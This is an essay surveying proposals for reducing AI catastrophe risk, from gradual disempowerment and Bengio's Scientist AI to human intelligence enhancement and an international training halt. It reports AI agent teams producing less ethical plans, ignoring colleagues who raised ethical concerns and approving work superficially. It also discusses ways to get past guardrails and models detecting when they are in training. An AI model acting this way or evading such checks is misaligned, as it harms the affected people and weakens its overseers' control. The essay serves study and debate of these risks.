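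Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its territory with machines could ignore a general strike. Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison, because governments that don't rely on their citizens' taxes are often less answerable to them. Norway is an encouraging exception, as it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But it still needs its citizens as soldiers, officials and workers.

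Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that gained from automation could spend part of their growing wealth to change the law and public opinion. Officials and managers who resisted these changes would fall behind those who didn't. Throughout, each AI system could be doing exactly what the company or ministry that owned it wanted.

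*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* replies that a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond, with powerful AI to help them, whereas it may be too late to respond to a coup once the threat is obvious. It also argues that human leaders are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to an aligned AI that governed better could be a grave mistake.

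If an aligned AI adviser warned people that a new arrangement would leave them powerless, they would have a strong reason to reject it, but the warning wouldn't remove the pressure to compete. A company director may believe her adviser and automate anyway, because holding back alone would ruin her company without changing the outcome. To prevent that outcome, people would have to act together while they still had the power to do so.

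Others doubt that AI will escape human institutions so easily. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that AI is a normal technology like electricity, whose effects depend on people and organisations and will therefore come slowly enough for them to adapt. Großmann agrees that people and institutions will shape AI's effects, but replies that institutions also adapt to new incentives, which can create new risks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that gradual scenarios share the assumption that technological progress continues uninterrupted as people lose power. This may be wrong, because mass unemployment might lead to revolt or economic collapse well before machines could replace everyone.

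Gradual disempowerment would require only machines that do nearly all useful work more cheaply than people, not superintelligence. The machines wouldn't need long-term goals, because competition between their owners would drive the process. It is plausible that people could lose influence this way, but less clear why they would lose all of it. Even a small share of a vast economy could keep everyone comfortable, if whoever held the rest continued to respect people's claim to that share.

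### When aligned parts form a harmful whole

Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", so a group of aligned systems need not be aligned as a group. Alignment is like lightness in this respect, since a wall made of light bricks can be very heavy.

Suppose ten fishing companies share a lake, and each follows the advice of an AI system that faithfully serves its owner. Catching an extra tonne earns a company $1,000 but reduces future catches by $3,000, a loss that all ten share equally. Each system correctly advises its owner to catch the extra tonne, for a net gain of $700. When all ten do so, each company gains $1,000 and loses $3,000.

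Aligned systems could also solve this problem. All ten owners would prefer a quota, and their systems might be much better than people at negotiating one and checking that everyone kept to it. The harm would remain only where the parties couldn't enforce an agreement, but those cases are serious because they include arms races between countries.

Groups of AI agents can also go wrong when every member has the same task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In ten of the twelve tasks, the AI acted as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal. Each of these tasks was based on conduct that a US agency had penalised, such as discriminatory lending. In the other two, the AI wrote software to recommend news articles or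 to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The researchers scored every result from 0 to 1 on business and on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, another AI model graded the proposals using principles from the constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. For the software, they measured the results directly. The news program, for example, scored higher on business if its articles drew more views and higher on ethics if fewer of them were false.

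On average, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. Shen and colleagues report that when a bank asked how to earn more from loans, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. It refused to target the most profitable borrowers and proposed a financial health programme instead. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics with a plan to find customers in poor neighbourhoods and keep refinancing their loans.

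Single agents refused tasks more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this explained only about 22 percent of the difference in ethics scores between single agents and teams on the consultancy tasks. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical, giving teams an average score of 0.38 and single agents 0.72.

The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers split the work into narrow pieces, so an agent preparing financial projections never considered whether the whole plan was wrong. When some agents raised ethical concerns, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. Changing the size and structure of the teams made little difference.

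Changing the model often mattered much more. The researchers repeated the comparison with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The ethics gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared in the consultancy and hospital tasks but not in the news task:

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
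| Hospital treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Two OpenAI models showed no consistent difference in ethics between working alone and working in teams, though one already scored poorly on ethics alone and the other was bad at following the teamwork instructions. Shen and colleagues also chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the results don't show how often teams behave worse in ordinary work.

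Großmann cites other studies in which groups of agents behaved differently from their individual members. In one by De Marzo and co-authors, agents that tended to conform could push a whole population towards the opposite of the opinion each would hold by default. He grants that none of these studies, including the one by Shen and colleagues, showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The results with Opus 4.5 suggest that some of the harm came from flaws in the individual models that better training can fix.

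The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have, such as corrigibility, and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has. This can happen without a superintelligence or a system with long-term goals, as the consultancy shows. The result would be a catastrophe only if the systems were far more powerful or controlled something like nuclear weapons.

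Researchers could respond by aligning groups as well as individuals. Großmann thinks this only shifts the problem, because aligned groups still interact with other groups, with governments and with the public. Engineers face a similar series of problems when they test an engine, then the aircraft and then the air traffic system. Flying is very safe, though engineers can keep correcting that system after accidents. Großmann's argument shows that nobody should infer the safety of a society from the safety of one model, but it leaves open whether people can make the society safe too.

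### A broader meaning of alignment

Some of these harms would count as alignment failures if alignment meant more than doing what designers or users intend. A system aligned with humanity as a whole would refuse to help the cultist and the plotter, and might warn the fishing companies that they were emptying the lake. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigibility, in the strong sense Yudkowsky probably intends, would prevent gradual disempowerment.

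Aligning AI systems with what humanity as a whole wants might prevent these harms, but someone still has to build such systems, decide what humanity wants (which people dispute), and persuade everyone to use them. Many buyers would prefer a system that put their own interests first. If even a few got one, they could have an advantage over everyone else.

A superintelligence that served all of humanity could prevent this by stopping anyone from building a rival. But people would have to give it, or whoever controlled it, more power than any government has ever had, and a mistake about its loyalties would be very hard to undo. Nielsen thinks that unless one organisation gains "totalitarian dominance", several parties will have superintelligences with conflicting aims, so he puts his hope in better governance. He acknowledges that people in 5000 BCE would have expected ruin had they known that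 individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, and that the rule of law and democracy helped prevent it. But those institutions took thousands of years to develop.

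## Capable systems without goals of their own

Many of the dangers described so far come from systems that pursue goals. A system without goals would have no reason to resist shutdown or gather power. If such a system could still do most of what people want from a superintelligence, they might never need to build one that pursues goals.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped found modern deep learning, leads work on the best-developed proposal of this sort. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it.

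### A predictor in place of an agent

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the system's actions to stating probabilities. They define a system as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another. Even a program that labels photographs would have a goal in this sense if its builders weighted one label twice as heavily as another.

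The design has two parts. The first, the world model, generates theories about what caused the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. If each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial weight, a theory that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

The second part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.7 gives a new drug a 1 percent chance of causing liver failure, and a theory with a weight of 0.3 gives it a 50 percent chance. The answer is

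0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 50% = 15.7%

A system that had settled on the better-supported theory would have answered 1 percent, and the warning would have been lost.

Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate this average. In principle, though, the data and the initial weights given to the theories determine one correct probability for each question, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. The system also keeps no memory between questions, which would make it hard to carry out a long plan.

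A language model learns to imitate what people write, including their lies. To avoid this, developers would rewrite the Scientist AI's training data so that it records "the builder wrote that the bridge is safe" rather than "the bridge is safe". One possible explanation for the builder's statement is then that the bridge is safe, and another is that the builder wanted to be paid. People could ask the AI whether the bridge is safe, not just what somebody would say about it.

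Scientists could use such a system to suggest hypotheses and design experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high. It would check its own answers in the same way. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user asking whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, but also a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so it gives no prediction.

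### Keeping goals out of training

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to develop the idea, gives an example of how a predictor could go wrong. A footballer playing for Brazil can forecast a match result accurately by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. If developers rewarded a predictor whenever its published forecasts came true, it might similarly learn to bring about the outcomes it predicts.

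*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes preventing this with "consequence-invariant" training. Developers would score the predictor against a fixed set of data, never on the effects of its answers. The predictor could still learn to predict consequences, such as how voters would react to a poll.

They also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of some chosen harm too far even with the guardrail in place:

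chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Untrained predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply a group's share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to miss the danger 100 times for each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

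Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, R may be far larger. If one predictor in 1,000 underestimates psychological harm in general, about one in 1,000 could make all the errors together, however many users there are. Good training should correct such a broad error, but then safety depends on the training having worked rather than on dangerous predictors being rare to begin with.

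Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could show that dangerous predictors are common by finding many of them, but a failed search wouldn't prove that they are rare. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build with the predictor's help.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero has published mainly theory so far. Bengio and colleagues specify what rewriting the training data must achieve, but they have no finished method for doing it, and they leave tests of their main assumptions to future work. In 2025 they noted that the methods they hope to use for weighting theories had worked only on short theories in narrow fields.

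One experiment on LawZero's research list tested language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one of several sentences, then asked the model which sentence it had been reading at the time. The models often answered perfectly. Since developers sometimes disturb models in a similar way during training, a model might be able to notice that it is in training. The result matters for safety research in general, but the experiment doesn't test whether a Scientist AI would work.

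According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero first wants to make a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models, and perhaps later a model of its own. In July 2026 LawZero announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale.

The early guardrail would lack some of the protection that the full design is meant to provide. Under the 2025 plan, developers would make it by retraining an existing frontier model, which has already learned to imitate people. They would train only the long-term version from scratch with the new method.

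### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposed another way to do without a single general agent. General capability would come from many AI services that each do a bounded task, including developing new services. For example, a drug company might use one service to suggest molecules, another to predict their side effects and a third to plan a trial. Each would stop when it had delivered its result, and people would decide what to do next.

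Drexler's services can pursue goals, as long as the goals are narrow and the work is limited, whereas a Scientist AI would have very broad knowledge but no goals. The two proposals are compatible. Bengio and colleagues accept that a narrow agent, such as one that drives a car, might be safe if its abilities are limited enough, but they warn that narrow systems could collude.

The services would also be easy to combine. A customer could connect the three drug services to a laboratory robot and let them run without supervision, and the result might be much closer to a general agent than any of its parts. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler says he assumes that concerns about agents are important.

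### Why people may turn tools into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that systems which only supply information will be less valuable and less intelligent than agents. The commercial part of the argument is that human approval slows a system down. If a person takes a minute to approve each action, 1,000 actions take almost 17 hours, while a competitor's system that acts without approval might finish in minutes.

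The other part is about learning. An agent can choose what to find out next, and a good choice saves a lot of work. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one object from a million, while guessing the objects one at a time takes about half a million guesses on average. A system with limited computing time also has to choose which calculations to do, and choosing well looks like pursuing a goal.

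Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor doesn't have to make these choices. Separate code that people can inspect could make them using the predictor's probabilities. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. Both predict the same result for one experiment, but for a second, one theory predicts a 90 percent chance of recovery and the other predicts 10 percent. The code can calculate, without preferring either result, that the second experiment would be more informative.

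This is a good answer for a system that chooses among a few approved experiments. It is weaker for one that may look for its own ways to become more accurate, because more computers and more data would improve almost any answer. Bengio and colleagues would let a learned component choose tools to improve accuracy, but not to affect the world. However, they leave the design of such a system to later work, and that system could again seek resources.

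An accurate predictor is also easy to turn into an agent on purpose. The user needs only a short program that

1. lists some possible actions,
2. asks the predictor how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal,
3. carries out the most promising action, and
4. reports the result to the predictor and starts again.

The whole arrangement has goals, even though the predictor still has none. The arrangement also has the problem of imperfect proxies, because it will tend to pick actions that the predictor overrates.

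Users might turn a tool into an agent because the tool's own advice recommends it. According to *Tools want to become agents*, a tool that looks for the best plan will identify itself as an exceptionally effective resource available to its owner. A hospital that asked how to reduce infections might get a plan in which the AI runs the hospital. *LLMs as a planning overhang* adds that good planning tools would make later agents more powerful from the start, and suggests that people might do better to develop agents sooner, before the tools become very good.

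Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users could build such an agent, deliberately or by accident. They propose having a guardrail check every question and answer, keeping the system secure, and backing both measures with laws and treaties. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would then use the untrusted system at all. One possible reason is that the untrusted system can act, while the guardrail only predicts.

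A guardrail also has to withstand repeated attempts. If it misses one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that can propose 10,000 different ones has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Shutting the agent down after the first blocked action would greatly reduce this risk, but the owner would have to be willing to stop using it. Someone who stole the predictor could remove the guardrail.

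Tools can be misused, but that doesn't make them worse than aligned agents, because anyone who knows how to build an aligned agent can probably use the same methods to build a misaligned one. The owners of a tool can at least choose to build neither.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of their book, objects that this definition assumes its conclusion, because it makes any sufficiently intelligent system an agent. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it.

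Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their online material that the two abilities blend together, since an accurate prediction sometimes requires an experiment. The reviewer answers that this shows only that systems that can't run experiments can't make some predictions. That seems right, and people could also run the experiments themselves. But the reviewer's answer doesn't settle how much a system would lose by never choosing its own actions. Byrnes thinks such a system could not reach superintelligence, and nobody has built a Scientist AI that could test this.

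If prediction and steering can be separated, the danger depends on what people build rather than on intelligence itself. This corrects the definition, but it doesn't show that the systems companies are building now are safe. The reviewer claims that engineers build the goal-setting parts of AI agents by traditional, interpretable methods. But TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* explains that developers also train models by rewarding the series of actions that solves a problem, so some of the steering is learned too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren’t AIs just tools?* that such training makes systems more driven as it makes them more effective, and that companies want agents because their customers do.

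### Whether this replaces alignment research

Dung and Mai count Scientist AI as an alignment strategy, under the heading "safety by design". This fits, because developers would still have to get a system to do what they intend. They would no longer have to give a powerful agent the right goals, but they would have to make a predictor honest and check that it had no hidden goals. They might also need to find out what it knows but doesn't report, a problem that Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved. These problems may well be easier than specifying everything people value.

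Even complete success would not stop others from building agents. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio told Fortune most leading laboratories are still pursuing them under pressure for quick profits. He added that a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands and needs strong governance. Guardrails could protect people from agents whose owners agree to use them, but protecting people from other agents would require enforced restrictions on dangerous ones.

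Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will find such rules easier to accept if they can get many of AI's benefits without agents. This is most plausible in fields such as medical research, where a good answer is very valuable even if people have to act on it themselves, and less plausible for an army that wants weapons that react faster than its enemy's.

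## Raising human intelligence first

If companies stopped building dangerous systems, somebody would still have to work out how to build a safe one, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers can. They propose halting work on superintelligence, raising the intelligence of some people, and giving those people years or decades to solve alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call this the most promising of several options but say they are very uncertain whether it would work. They are much surer that the halt would have to come first, because enhanced researchers couldn't beat AI companies in a race.

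### Knowing when a plan will fail

Yudkowsky and Soares think people working on alignment can't tell real understanding from the feeling of it, like the alchemists who believed they had learned to turn lead into gold. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but a mistake about a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would rarely expect a plan to work when it wouldn't.

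Raising human intelligence could help a lot even if enhanced people had no better ideas than anyone else, because they might be better at rejecting bad plans. Suppose one alignment plan in 20 would work, and reviewers approve every good plan but also 20 percent of the bad ones. An approved plan then has about a 21 percent chance of working. If smarter reviewers approved just 1 percent of the bad plans, the chance would be about 84 percent.

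In the forum discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, one commenter asks how a person with an IQ of 200 could control a machine with an IQ of 2,000. Another replies that the person would only have to design a machine that didn't need controlling. The same commenter suggests that an organisation devoted to being certain before it acts would be an easier way to reduce overconfidence. That could make people search harder for flaws, but it wouldn't help with flaws that none of them could understand. A third thinks alignment is a young field that needs more time and money. If so, a halt to AI development would be enough, without enhancing human intelligence.

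Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhanced people to AIs as researchers because people already have human motives. They expect modestly smarter people to keep those motives, since such people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else.

### Choosing among embryos

Companies already sell embryo selection. During IVF, a clinic usually creates several embryos. A company reads their DNA and gives each a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. The parents can then have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

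In September 2026 the start-up Nucleus Genomics advertised a gain of 14 IQ points from embryo selection. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo would be about 7 points. A 2019 study in *Cell* had estimated that gain at about 3 points.

*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) allows a rough check. It compared 4,642 pairs of siblings in Britain and 736 in another group, and found that a difference of one standard deviation in a new score went with a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations in general ability. Siblings have only half the genetic variance of the whole population, as The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out, so their scores vary about 0.71 times as much.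 The best of ten embryos will on average score 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, and an IQ standard deviation is 15 points:

expected gain = 15 × 0.45 × 0.71 × 1.54 ≈ 7 points

More embryos would help less and less. By the same formula, the best of 100 would gain about 12 points.

The sibling comparisons are real evidence that such scores predict ability, and they reduce the risk of mistaking the effects of a family's wealth for the effects of its genes. But the gain from choosing an embryo is still a projection, because companies haven't sold the service for long enough for the resulting children to be tested as adults. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the screening experimental and says most of the data come from modelling. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use the screening.

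An average gain of 7 points would not produce the researchers that Yudkowsky and Soares want. The method could still matter if millions of parents used it, because a small shift in the average has a large effect on the extremes. Among their children, the share with an IQ above 145 would roughly quadruple, from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 180.

### Editing genes and making eggs and sperm

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on raising human intelligence, thinks much larger gains are possible. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) describes several ways to produce a cell with a very high polygenic score. Scientists could use CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA at chosen places, to change many variants in a stem cell. Or they could make cells in a dish shuffle their chromosomes, as the body does when it makes eggs and sperm, then keep the best cells, combine them and repeat.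 This second method would fit many rounds of selection into a few months.

To make a baby, they would then have to turn the chosen cell into an egg, a sperm or an embryo. Making eggs and sperm from other cells is called in vitro gametogenesis. Japanese researchers produced mice this way in 2012, but Benson-Tilsen calls the human version the main bottleneck. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and scientists don't fully understand which marks a healthy embryo needs.

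He estimates that these methods could raise a score by 10 standard deviations. If the score explains about 12 percent of the differences in IQ, each of those standard deviations should add roughly a third of a standard deviation of IQ, for a total gain of about 50 points.

This is a much bolder projection than the one for embryo selection. Probably nobody has ever scored 10 standard deviations above average, so nobody knows whether the variants would still add up in the same way. A commenter who runs a gene-editing company notes that breeders have raised the weight of chickens by about 40 standard deviations. Those chickens have many health problems, which the commenter blames on breeders caring more about growth than health. Benson-Tilsen discusses "Algernon's law", the idea that evolution would already have made any easy improvement to the brain that had no drawbacks. He thinks there are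 ways round it. For instance, a brain that needs more food is no longer much of a handicap.

Even a gain of 50 points would bring an otherwise average child only to an IQ of 150. His own goal is many people 7 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of about 205. Better scores or exceptionally able parents might make up part of the difference.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the technique could plausibly be ready in 5 to 10 years with between $200 million and $1 billion in funding. The gene-editing founder guessed 5 to 8 years and complained that a promising project lacked $4 million for tests on primates. Both want more people to fund this work, so their estimates may well be optimistic.

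### Changing adult brains

Gene editing could in principle give adults some of the same variants, which would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But it would have to reach billions of brain cells without damaging them, and many of the genes have their effect before adulthood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper bound on the gain is 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, though nobody has shown that editing genes in an adult's brain raises intelligence.

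A brain–computer interface uses electrodes to read signals from neurons and send signals back. Benson-Tilsen doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would help much with hard conceptual problems, because nobody knows what the computer should do with the signals. He sees more promise in linking distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, and letting the neurons learn to use the connection. He gives no reliable estimate of the gain.

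He thinks a large effect would probably take more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000 and kill more neurons than they record. *What does LessWrong EA think of human intelligence* includes a 2023 estimate that Neuralink's implant fell short by a factor of about 100,000, if the goal is a link as fast as the one between the two halves of the brain. If each tenfold improvement took five years, going from 10,000 connections to a million would take 10 years, and closing the 100,000-fold gap would take 25.

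In *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* (2026), Benson-Tilsen argues that methods for raising adults' intelligence would probably take decades. Researchers can learn which genes affect intelligence from the billions of people already alive, but they would have to test a new brain treatment on volunteers and perhaps wait a year for each result. He says he would probably leave his own work to join a project to raise adults' intelligence if it were on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

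### Emulating a brain

Whole brain emulation would copy a brain's workings into a computer. Researchers would record the brain's activity, slice and scan it after death, and build a model in which the same causes produce the same behaviour. The emulation would have memories the person never wrote down, whereas a chatbot trained on her diary might sound like her but would have to invent them. An emulation might also run faster than a brain and make copies of itself, so an IQ score would understate what it could do.

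*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that scientists have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit-fly brains and can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse. Their models reproduce particular behaviours of a small worm and the activity of known circuits in the fly. But according to the report, nobody has recorded every electrical spike from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain, and nobody can reliably work out what a neuron does from its wiring alone.

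The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in a worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Large computers have run simulations close to the size of a human brain, but these use simplified neurons and don't copy any particular person's brain.

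Forecasts for brain emulation vary widely. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview cites a prediction market that put the chance of emulation by 2039 at 48 percent, though another commenter warns that such markets are weak evidence about distant events. Benson-Tilsen expects emulation to take longer than the genetic methods. He also considers it very dangerous. Partial success could help people build AI, and an imperfect copy might have distorted values, so emulation could create the problem that enhanced people are supposed to solve.

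### How long the halt would have to last

For genetic methods, the halt would have to last until scientists had developed the technique and the children had grown up. Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years for them to grow up. A reader of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* estimates that an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher, which seems more realistic for work this difficult.

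| Method | Projected gain | Time until the technique is ready | Time until enhanced people can do research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | 3 to 7 IQ points, best of ten | On sale now | 20 to 25 years |
| Editing or repeated selection, with lab-made eggs or sperm | About 50 points | 5 to 10 years if well funded | 25 to 35 years |
| Gene editing in adults | 30 to 45 points at most | Probably decades | Probably decades |
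| Brain interfaces | No reliable estimate | Probably decades | Probably decades |
| Brain emulation | No reliable estimate | Unknown | Unknown |

Enhanced researchers would then need time to solve alignment. If that took 10 years, the halt would have to last 35 to 45 years with the stronger genetic methods. A more cautious programme would take longer. One commenter guessed that the technique would take about 50 years to mature, because scientists would want to see a lightly modified generation reach adulthood before attempting larger changes.

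Benson-Tilsen agrees that genetic methods are almost useless if AI that can take over the world arrives within 15 years. He thinks nobody should be confident that it will, and that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if the chance is high. If such AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it hasn't arrived is about 13 percent after 40 years and 8 percent after 50. If enhanced people would make the world safe, having them do so after 40 years instead of 50 lowers the total risk by about 5 percentage points.

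But the plan depends heavily on the halt, because it has an 87 percent chance of being too late even after 40 years. A halt would need a yearly failure risk of about 0.3 percent or less to have a 90 percent chance of lasting 35 years.

### Whether smarter people would make AI safer

Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would lower the risk from AI. One of its arguments is based on Bostrom's "reversal test". Most people don't think making everyone less intelligent would reduce the risk. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best, so more intelligence would probably help.

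The reversal test challenges anyone who thinks the present level of human intelligence is ideal, but Benson-Tilsen admits that it isn't a proof. Its premise that lower intelligence would increase the risk is also open to doubt. A less intelligent population might take much longer to invent dangerous AI, and it isn't obvious that slower progress on safety would outweigh that delay. If lower intelligence would reduce the risk, the test gives no reason to expect that higher intelligence would also reduce it.

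Benson-Tilsen also gives other reasons why greater human intelligence should increase safety more than danger. He thinks building a good superintelligence takes far more understanding than building a lethal one, just as operating on a patient takes years of training while injuring one with a knife is easy. Extra ability should therefore matter more for the good outcome. Smarter people might also cure diseases without advanced AI, which would weaken one of the main reasons for building it. And if nearly all of the world's most capable people warned against building it, AI developers would find the warnings harder to dismiss.

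In January 2026 he published the opposing case, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, though he notes that he doesn't believe many of its arguments. Perhaps the most serious is that raising human intelligence would speed up AI development more than alignment research. AI developers can work on many ideas in parallel and quickly see which ones succeed. Alignment researchers get less useful feedback, and they may depend more on patience and wisdom, which IQ tests don't measure well. Bright people may also prefer AI development because it is exciting and pays well.

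A halt would only partly prevent this. Governments can find large data centres, but they would struggle to detect theoretical research that needs only ordinary computers. Benson-Tilsen expects such research to benefit especially from very able people. Enhancement could therefore make a halt harder to maintain just when the enhanced people were ready to start work.

He also responds to the reversal test. Laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change could do harm even if no particular level of intelligence is best. That is a reason to enhance people slowly, which would lengthen the halt.

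One commenter points out that millions of people already have IQs above 145, and almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. The commenter infers that good judgement about what matters may have little to do with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen says this is probably the most important open question for him. The plan could still work if only a small share of enhanced people chose to work on alignment, but if one in 50 did, a team of 100 would require 5,000 enhanced children.

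### Dangerous knowledge and concentrated power

Nielsen objects that advocates of enhancing human intelligence misunderstand the danger, because enhanced biologists could find a recipe for ruin just as a superintelligence could. He also fears that companies that make brain interfaces, or their regulators, could use the interfaces to control what people think.

Enhanced people would probably find dangerous knowledge more slowly than a superintelligence would, because they can't quickly make many copies of themselves. This would give others longer to prepare defences. But if enhanced people aligned a superintelligence, the danger Nielsen describes would return. Their success would answer the timing claim, that people won't learn to align such systems soon enough, but not the insufficiency claim, that aligned systems could still be unsafe. Enhanced people might also find better ways to govern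 dangerous technology, though Nielsen's argument gives no reason to expect them to find those first.

Limiting enhancement to a small, carefully chosen team might reduce the chance that somebody misuses it, but it would concentrate power. Yudkowsky and Soares call the fear of a power grab entirely reasonable. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and have them work in a well-designed institution. To seize power, the team would still need other people to fight and govern for it, unlike plotters with an obedient AI workforce. The team could do the most harm if it controlled the first superintelligence.

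Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting access would be impractical and unfair, so he assumes that anyone could use the technology. Open access would spread the power more widely but would also let more people find dangerous knowledge. Even then, the benefits might be unequal. The cognitive score tested on siblings kept only 66 percent of its effect among African Americans, so the same procedure would help their children less.

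Children can't consent to changes made before birth, and editing mistakes could pass to their descendants. Selecting among existing embryos avoids the second problem because it doesn't alter their DNA. Many countries ban heritable editing. After the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in China in 2018, a court sentenced him to three years in prison. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (2026) discusses whether governments should prohibit even selection or allow it with caution. A programme to create exceptional researchers would also pressure the children to take up the work. If they were as free as other people to refuse, there would be no guarantee that a halt lasting decades would end with a team ready to solve alignment.

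## Delay by agreement

Enhanced researchers would need a halt in AI development lasting decades, and no single country could provide one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work on MIRI's governance team, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but no one else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a halt that covers every country.

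### What the draft would ban

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of the council that runs it. The coalition would limit the computation that anyone could use to train a model, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and would have to accept monitoring.
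- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without asking.

The upper limit is low. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. People could still use existing models and develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

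The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban but think a halt would fail without it, because better algorithms can produce more capable AI with the same computation.

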